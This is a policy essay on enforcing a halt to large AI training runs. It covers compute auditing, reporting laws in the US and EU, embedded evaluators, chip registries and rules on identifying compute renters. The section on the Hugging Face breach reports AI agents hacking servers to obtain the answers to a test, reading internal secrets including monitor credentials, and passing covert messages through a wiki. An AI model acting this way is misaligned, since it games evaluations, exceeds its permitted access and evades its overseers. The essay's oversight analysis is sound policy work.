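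Bills work less well for the largest developers. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has about 2.2 billion chip-hours in a quarter, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 0.3 per cent of them. An auditor could not find a run that small in an invoice and would need the logs of the scheduling software, which record each job, who started it and the chips it occupied. To check that a log describes real training, the auditor can load a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training on the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because large clusters don't round numbers identically every time.

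Interviews can reveal models that the company left out of the logs it handed over. An auditor could ask engineers separately for the code names of the models they used that week and compare the answers with the register. Tests can also reveal undeclared models, for example if the company's internal coding assistant clearly outperforms every model the company has declared.

### The American scheme of 2023 to 2025

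The United States came close to a system of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very large models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the model parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own definitions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

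In January 2024 the department used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make the reports compulsory. BIS ran the first round as a pilot survey. The government did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how complete they were.

BIS proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would have to notify BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same duty would apply to anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated that complying would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly two months of one employee's time at each company.

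The six-month horizon was the proposal's most useful feature for enforcing a moratorium, but the quarterly calendar left a gap. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run immediately would not have had to notify BIS until 15 July. With 100,000 H100s, it could have finished a 10^26 run by the middle of May.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. BIS never issued a final version, and the quarterly reports never began. Since then, the federal government has relied largely on information that companies volunteer. In May 2026, for example, Google and Microsoft agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, as reported in Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CAISI learns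 from such testing about the models a company chooses to submit.

### Duties in Europe and the American states

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition could require notice before training ends. According to Recital 112, providers can know this early because they have to allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It appears to have published neither the list nor a count of notifications, so outsiders cannot judge how well the notification duty works.

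The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

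Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the provider has to notice the incident first. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when.

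California's SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model, but the company does not have to tell the state that it has started. It must publish a report when it releases the model. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

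The summaries on internal use are the closest American law comes to regular reporting on unreleased models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, offers a common format for such reports, covering safeguards and remaining risk. A company could follow this format without giving the regulator a list of training runs. Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act lists both development and deployment among the activities it regulates, but Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment.

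Congress has considered bringing some of these duties into federal law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require model cards, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, taking the text from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A separate House bill of 25 June, apparently the AI Incident Reporting Act of 2026, would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

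House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Both House bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then. Senators have drafted a disclosure measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, as *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September. Another Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, this draft could end California's reports on internal use without replacing them.

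### The model behind the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into its servers, looking for the answers to a hacking test. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but could not work out whose model was responsible, and its notice, quoted by the software developer Willison, described the model as "still not known".

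OpenAI's security staff made the connection on 20 July and the company went public the next day. In its statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. The public learned roughly how large and how old the model was only on 26 August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and dated the start of its reinforcement learning to May or June.

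OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble long before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, a team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. It asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The researchers learned a good deal about that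 week, but it did not include the episode in May.

The table sets out whether existing or proposed duties would have told a government about the research model.

| Duty | Would it have applied? | When the authority would have heard |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification of large models | Doubtful, because OpenAI never put the model on the market | Before or during training |
| EU incident report | Perhaps, through GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the breach | By about 25 July |
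| California summary of internal risk | Yes, but it need not list models | On the company's reporting schedule |
| California incident report | Open to dispute | By about 4 August |
| New York incident report | Not yet in force | Never |
| Abandoned BIS rule | Only if training exceeded 10^26 operations | By 15 April if already planned, otherwise by 15 July |

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in a legal analysis that using a model internally can bring it under the act, although the exception for scientific research complicates this. The argument would be fairly strong for a coding assistant that a company's whole staff relies on, but weak for a prototype used only in experiments.

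California's incident definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and does not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents attacked OpenAI's own systems during a hacking test, so the company could dispute that the definition covers the attack.

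Both incident deadlines also fall after OpenAI's public statement. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. On these dates, the EU would not have learned of it any sooner under the incident rules. Only the BIS rule was clearly designed to reveal training plans in advance whether or not a company meant to sell the model. Even under that rule, disclosure would have depended on whether BIS counted reinforcement learning together with the original training run.

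### Registering runs in advance

A government could close the gap by requiring companies to register training runs before starting them. The rule would cover any run above a set size and any further training of a model already above it, whatever the company planned to do with the result. The research model would then have been on an official list by June at the latest. Registration would also simplify enforcement, because an inspector who found a large unregistered run would not have to prove what the model could do.

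Developers can fairly object that research doesn't follow a plan. OpenAI was training several research models that spring, and teams stop, restart and combine runs as results come in. The law could allow for this by letting a company register a research programme with a compute budget and report each run within a day or so of starting it. Setting the size at which runs must be registered would be harder. A register that starts at the legal limit would omit runs approaching it, so registration would have to start well below that limit.

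### Auditors inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, a practice called embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop defines the practice as employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission suggests that evaluators might see training data, usage logs, monitoring systems, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. They might also be told about new training methods before the company uses them.

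Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The dates support this, but an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in May and the testing continued, so an evaluator who noticed the same thing would also have needed someone to report it to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by AI policy researchers at GovAI, recommends a clear escalation route, continuous work, and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

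GovAI would begin with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intend. These are sensible subjects for assessing risk, but a moratorium would also need auditors to take an inventory. They would need to read the scheduling logs, browse the storage where companies keep their models, and compare both with the register.

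Actual access has been narrower so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI and Apollo have agreed limits on what the staff can see, and Apollo may describe those limits publicly. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

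An auditor whose findings could send someone to prison should probably be a public official, though a private evaluator with a known outlook can still do useful research on risk. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, thinks the field is less independent than this implies, because many evaluation groups share board members, former AI company staff and funding from charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. He also notes that the idea of embedding evaluators borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, who work for the federal regulator. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has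 proposed a similar arrangement, with EU safety teams inside the AI companies.

### Protecting staff who report

A company could hide a training run from an auditor, but it would still need engineers to carry it out. The AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but it protects only those responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. A technician who noticed ten thousand chips working on an unregistered job might not qualify. A moratorium would need to protect contractors and data-centre staff as well, and to let people report any unregistered run without having to show that it was dangerous.

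### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to worry about a register, because a rival that knew the size, timing and starting model of a training run could infer much of the developer's strategy. But the regulator can keep most of this information confidential, since enforcement doesn't require the public to see it. Auditors' published reports are a harder case. The Commission's workshop will consider when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should indicate what is missing and whether the omissions affect the conclusions. METR's statement on redactions is a workable template, provided that the evaluator writes it and the company cannot veto it.

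Security is the stronger objection. A file listing every frontier model and where its parameters are stored would interest any foreign intelligence service, and each auditor with broad access is another person a spy could bribe or impersonate. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, worked with specialists to identify the risks created by different types of outside access and to suggest safeguards. The simplest precaution is for auditors to work on the company's premises and equipment, so that no parameters leave the building. GovAI argues that embedding auditors in this way allows deeper access under tighter controls.

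The register should hold hashes and compute figures, never the parameters, and the regulator should keep its copy off the companies' networks. According to Constantin, during the July incident OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert in June.

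## Recording who owns the chips

A regulator can't check a developer's chip-hours without knowing how many chips the developer controls, and hardware is almost the only evidence it can use to find developers it has never heard of. The United States has no official list of who owns AI chips. Companies' sales records and accounts contain much of the information needed to make one, and outside researchers have compiled a rough version from published figures.

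### What sales records already reveal

Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, and that the equivalent of perhaps 16 million was running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million.

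The five American "hyperscalers", Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock, while Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoreWeave, which rents out chips, at about 850,000 and xAI at 550,000. The remaining 17 per cent or so, more than three million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners for whom there is no public breakdown. Many are probably smaller cloud companies, of which there are dozens. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the total because they rent nearly all the hardware they use (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*).

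The estimates start from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre sales goes to its largest customers, slightly over half in the quarter to January 2026, but gives no figure for each. Epoch AI divides that share up using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11 per cent. It then checks whether each company's capital spending could have paid for the chips. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that the researchers raised its share to about 13 per cent. They also allow for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, a dollar buys them

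(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, that comes to 3 to 6 per cent more chips, which is small next to the doubt about the shares themselves.

Company filings can be more exact. Before going public in 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that it had ended 2024 with 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. During 2025 it published only its capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converted this into about 497,000 chips, using estimates of the power each type draws. At market rents, a fleet that grew to that size should have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

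Most of the figures are less precise than that. The 90 per cent intervals for chip sales typically span a factor of two. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for one site in Texas, but Epoch AI thinks 400,000 chips should cost about half that. The ownership figures also stop at December 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grew at the same rate in 2026, more than half of today's computing power was added after December 2025.

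A government could learn more by asking the companies. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, yet it can tell investors what share reaches the hyperscalers, so it presumably keeps some record of the final customers. Customs declarations help track chips that cross a border, and Epoch AI has combined them with production data to estimate how chips are spread among countries. But the importer may be only a distributor, and customs declarations don't cover servers moved within a country, such as from Texas to Virginia.

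Export licences can carry more detail. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), American firms that sell certain chips to China have had to identify their customers as thoroughly as a bank would since January 2026, and to show that those customers do the same with theirs. Sales between American companies need no licence.

### What a registry would record

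A registry must first define the chips it covers. It should define them by performance, because a list of product names would go out of date within months. American export rules use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000 in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The main threshold in the 2023 export rules was 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores a little more than that, so a registry would have to set a higher threshold or exempt gaming cards.

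Each chip then needs an identifier that is hard to fake. A serial number printed on a circuit board's label is easy to change, but a secret key that the factory burns into the chip is much harder to copy. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have such a key, so that customers can confirm the hardware is genuine. An inspector could send the chip a random number and check that it signs the number with the right key.

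After that, the registry tracks the chip for the rest of its life. Wherever possible, someone other than the owner should hold a record that could expose a false entry.

| Event | Who files | What they record | Who could expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Type, performance, serial number | The factory |
| Assembly | Server maker | Which chips went into which server | Chip designer |
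| First sale | Seller and buyer | Legal owner, parent company, delivery address | Each other |
| Installation or move | Owner | Building and date | Data-centre operator |
| Resale or long lease | Both parties | New owner or holder | Lender or insurer |
| Repair or replacement | Owner | Old and new serial numbers | Chip designer |
| Scrapping | Owner | Serial numbers destroyed | Recycler |

Chips are most likely to drop out of the records when they are resold. The law could keep the seller responsible for each chip until the buyer confirms the transfer. A company that shipped 5,000 H100s to a buyer that never confirmed the transfer would remain responsible for them, so it would have good reason to find out who the buyer was.

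Scrapping needs similar care. If 2 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster fail each year, the owner must account for 2,000 failed chips. If those chips were still working, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five months. A failed chip should therefore stay on the owner's account until the manufacturer or a licensed recycler confirms receiving it.

BIS is the obvious American agency to keep the registry, since it already oversees chip exports. Officials enforcing a moratorium would need to search it by owner and by building. Customs officers, lenders and buyers of second-hand servers would only need to enter a serial number to see whether a chip is missing, much as people check whether a used car is stolen. The public could see totals, but few people should be able to open the full file, because it includes addresses that would be useful to thieves and saboteurs.

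A modest fine per chip would be enough for late filing. Deliberately making false entries should be a crime, and the government should be able to seize unregistered chips. It could also forbid chip designers to supply, repair or update hardware for anyone who keeps unregistered chips. That would hurt large owners quickly, because they constantly buy new chips and replace broken ones.

### Five proposals

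Shortly before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a chip registry. It expected a first version to require chipmakers to register the chips they make and owners to report transfers. It left out security features on the chips themselves, which it thought would be difficult to build and could probably be bypassed. In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked BIS to add a registry to its planned reporting rule. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed that BIS register large clusters and the individual chips in them. Chipmakers would report large purchases and who made them, and data centres would report which chips they hold.

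In August 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended that chipmakers keep track of their customers and that BIS gather that information into a registry (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, goes much further and proposes a US-Chinese agreement under which each country would know where all the other's chips are. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go beyond record-keeping and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Owners of larger clusters would have to declare them and either admit inspectors or move the chips to a facility that does.

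| Proposal | Chips covered | Main duty | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | High-end AI chips | Makers register chips | Owner reports it |
| Chaudhry | Clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Makers, buyers and data centres report | Large owners report significant sales |
| Fist and colleagues | Chips from US chipmakers | Makers report customers | Not spelled out |
| Plan A | AI chips generally | Factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspection | Government must permit it |
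| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners keep chips in monitored facilities | Authorities track new chips from production |

Fist and colleagues' version would be the easiest to start, because a few companies already hold the data. It would be enough for a halt that binds a handful of named developers but would work badly for a general ban, because chipmakers can lose track of servers that their customers resell. Chaudhry's three sets of reports are better for a general ban. If Nvidia reports selling 20,000 chips to a company and data centres report housing 15,000 for it, BIS can ask about the other 5,000.

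Each of the purely American schemes would be hard to apply abroad. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them to the US government. The United States could try to impose this requirement by expanding its foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and by cutting off companies that refuse. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object strongly. Under Plan A and the draft treaty, other governments would collect the information themselves, but both depend on China's agreement.

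### How large a holding should count

The right cut-off for a registry depends on how quickly a given number of chips could break the law. At the speed and efficiency assumed earlier for an H100,

days needed = total FLOP / (3.5 × 10^19 × number of H100s)

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
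| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

BIS's proposed reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which Chaudhry adopted for the registry, corresponds to the bottom row. It suited a rule about runs of 10^26 FLOP, but under the Sanders-Casar limit of 10^25 FLOP, the owner of 90,000 H100s could stay off the registry and finish an illegal run in a little over three days.

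That threshold also counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the number of bits. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so 50,000 of them would reach the threshold if officials counted 8-bit operations. The threshold applies only to machines that share one data centre and a fast network, so a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would have no cluster to register if officials counted 16-bit operations. A rule based on each owner's total would cover that company.

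A reasonable aim is to register everyone with enough chips to reach the legal limit within a year. That takes about 8,000 H100s for a limit of 10^26, 800 for 10^25 and 80 for 10^24. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 800 would cost about $25 million and 80 about $2.5 million. Registering owners of 800 or more would mostly cover companies with a serious computing business, while lowering the threshold to 80 would bring in universities and hospitals.

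The treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents leaves a wide margin below its ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, but gives much less protection against unmonitored runs above 10^22 FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins. Sixteen H100s could do a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days without an inspector on site. As chips improve, the threshold will also cover ever smaller machines. Epoch AI's figures for Oracle's Texas site imply that an Nvidia Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so a single server with eight of them already exceeds the threshold.

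A major reason for such a low threshold is that small groups could pool their chips. Sixty groups with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in a month by training one model over the internet, though in practice slow connections waste much of the computing power. Alexander notes that the largest successful run of this kind had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. A run of that size would fall far below a limit set near the frontier, but if a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, it would reach 10^24, the most the treaty would allow anyone.

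### Where the records would fail

Every chip now in use was sold before any registry existed. If the total stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips will make up 40 per cent of the world's computing power a year after a registry opens and 16 per cent after two years. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which does not shrink when other people buy more, so they reject the view that a government can simply register new chips and wait. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

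A registry would therefore have to start with a compulsory stocktake. Owners above the cut-off would report their chips' serial numbers by a fixed date, and officials would check these against the designers' lists of chips shipped. Hyperscalers should be able to get the serial numbers from their asset records. The roughly three million H100-equivalents spread among lesser-known owners would be difficult to account for, especially where a distributor has gone out of business or a server has changed hands twice.

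A complete list of legal owners could still fail to show who controls the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips to whoever seems to control them, because legal ownership is often complicated. Outside investors share ownership of some of xAI's data centres, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar arrangement. In other cases, a technology company owns the chips but has pledged them to a lender as collateral. Each entry should therefore name the legal owner, its parent company, any lender with a claim on the chips and the company entitled to use them.

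Owners can use shell companies to exploit the same complexity. Twenty companies with 700 H100s each would all stay under a cut-off of 800, although one person might control all 14,000. The registry has to add up all the chips that each person ultimately controls, and officials need evidence beyond what the companies file, such as a shared bank account or delivery address.

A moratorium could also make ownership less stable. Companies that borrowed to buy chips for training would lose the income they expected, and some would default. Their lenders would then own thousands of servers they did not want to run, and would look for buyers. Resales could surge in the first months of a halt, while officials were still correcting the opening stocktake.

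A registry that starts with a sale to an outside customer would miss most of Google's TPUs, which Google designs mainly for its own data centres. By the end of 2025 Google had almost 4 million H100-equivalents of them. According to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. A registry that starts at manufacture would include these chips, as well as those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership estimates because the numbers are much smaller. Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that a registry would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, but that figure counted only chips for sale.

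American records can provide little information about Chinese-made chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, and Epoch AI cannot divide Huawei's sales among individual buyers. Fist and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would leave American chipmakers supplying virtually all AI chips. If China keeps expanding its own production, their registry will cover a shrinking share of the world's AI chips. Records of American chips in China are poor as well. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled there in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers have officially bought from Nvidia since 2022.

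### The surveillance objection

When the AI Futures Project published Plan A in the summer of 2026, several critics called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied that governments already regulate many ordinary industries this way. His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. He concedes that the system annoys patients and doctors and sometimes causes shortages, but says it has not produced a police state. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories.

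He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. He also points out that the people alarmed by Plan A seem not to have noticed the customer checks the Trump administration imposed in January. An H100 costs about $40,000, so laptop owners would not need a licence.

This is a good reply for a registry of factories, cloud companies and other large owners, because a record that Microsoft has 30,000 chips in a building in Iowa reveals nothing about anyone's private life. The comparison with medicines becomes less reassuring as the cut-off falls to include smaller owners, because the drug database records what individual patients take. Besides keeping records, Plan A would eventually give both the United States and China the means to halt the chips remotely, and it would ban the training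 of new open-weight models. Alexander accepts that the ban would be a real loss of freedom.

Convergence Analysis describes the subtler worry that a registry, though it restricts nothing by itself, makes later restrictions easier to impose, including limits on how much computing power an organisation may have. People who distrust the government that would write those limits have a reason to oppose the registry even if they would never appear in it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse some of the powers in their proposed treaty, but they think having no halt is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control among countries as safeguards.

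How small a device governments would have to monitor depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander concludes that nobody could do this secretly, and expects consumer hardware to become a concern only if production roughly doubles, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. But if the compute needed for a model of fixed ability keeps falling threefold a year, the same model would need only about 0.1 per cent of those devices after four years. In one respect Plan A would speed up this fall, because it requires companies to publish their research. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to avoid monitoring consumer computers, because they consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

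Congress could address some of these concerns by writing the cut-off into the statute, so that BIS could not extend the registry to smaller owners on its own. But whenever better algorithms made smaller clusters capable of a forbidden run, officials would have to wait for new legislation before they could register those clusters.

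## Finding out who rents the computing power

A complete chip registry would identify the owner of every large cluster, but many of those owners make their money by renting out chips and have never trained a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, would hardly appear in it. A moratorium binds whoever does the training, so the government also has to identify who controls each large block of computing time.

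Rentals are harder to record than sales, which produce an invoice and a delivery. A chip may have one owner for five years and hundreds of users in that time. A user can rent it through a form on a website and finish the same afternoon, without any hardware moving.

### From the landlord to the final user

A university may own, operate and use its own computing cluster, but large commercial sites usually split these roles among several companies. In Abilene, Texas, for example, Crusoe built a data centre with money from the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the data centre and installs the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The public knows about this arrangement because the companies announced it. Each party in such a chain holds different documents.

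| Party | What it holds | What that reveals | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Lease of the land or building | The operator | Chips and their users |
| Operator | Contracts for space, power bills, entry logs | Who pays for each hall | What the machines are doing |
| Chip owner | Purchase invoice, equipment lease | Serial numbers, the company leasing the servers | That company's customers |
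| Lender | Loan agreement, list of collateral | The chips and often the main rental contract | Short rentals |
| Cloud provider | Customer agreement, usage bill | Account holder, chip-hours, site | A reseller's customers |
| Reseller | Its own agreements and bills | The tenant's account and payments | Who works behind the tenant's name |
| Tenant | Rental bill, list of logins | Who can use the machines | Who owns the chips |
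| Final user | Code, training logs, saved models | What the run produced | Often even the address of the building |

A bank that finances a cluster may know the main tenant's name even when the landlord does not. The bank expects rent to repay the loan, so it will want to read the long-term rental contract and check the tenant's credit.

The chain is shortest at a company like Google, which designs its chips, runs the data centres and bills the customers itself. It tends to be longest among the smaller cloud companies, many of which rent their buildings and borrow to buy their chips.

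### A developer that no public record names

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn Labs, wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP after a halt has begun. It needs 4,000 H100s for 72 days, or about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million.

The Ohio building belongs to a property trust named in the county's land records. An operator called Northbank leases it and took out the building permit. A Delaware company bought the chips with a bank loan, and the bank filed a public notice of its claim on them. The Delaware company leases the servers to a cloud firm, which advertises the site to customers. The cloud firm sells a three-month block of computing time to a reseller, which rents it to Fenwick Analytics, a consultancy that a lawyer registered last spring. Fenwick has no staff, and eleven engineers at Tarn have its passwords.

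Anyone who searched the land records, permits and loan notices would find the trust, Northbank, the Delaware company and the bank. Fenwick is in the register of companies, but nothing there connects it with Ohio. Tarn is in none of these records.

To trace the computing power from the building to Tarn, an official would need Northbank's contract, the equipment lease, the cloud firm's customer file, the reseller's customer file and finally proof of who controls Fenwick. If each demand took two weeks, the official would reach Tarn on day 70 of a 72-day run. The last step would be especially slow in the United States, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners to the government.

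### Know-your-customer rules

Officials could avoid this search if providers collected the information before the rental began. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules similarly require banks to identify a customer before opening an account. A KYC rule for computing power would apply to everyone who sells time on chips, including resellers.

The provider would first check the customer's legal name, registration, address and means of payment against documents. It would then look for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. A common test is a stake of 25 per cent or substantial control by other means. For Fenwick, this might reveal only the lawyer's name, so the provider should also ask who employs the people with logins, which Tarn would find much harder to answer without lying.

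Checking every customer this thoroughly would be wasteful, since most rent a few chips for a few hours. A sensible threshold for the full check is a tenth of the legal limit over any twelve months. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, that is about 690,000 H100-hours, or 960 chips for a month or 80 for a year, which costs around $1.4 million. The provider should apply the test when the customer reserves the chips, because the largest customers could finish an illegal run before their first monthly bill.

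Bills give chip-hours, and the law counts operations, so the provider has to convert:

estimated FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × efficiency

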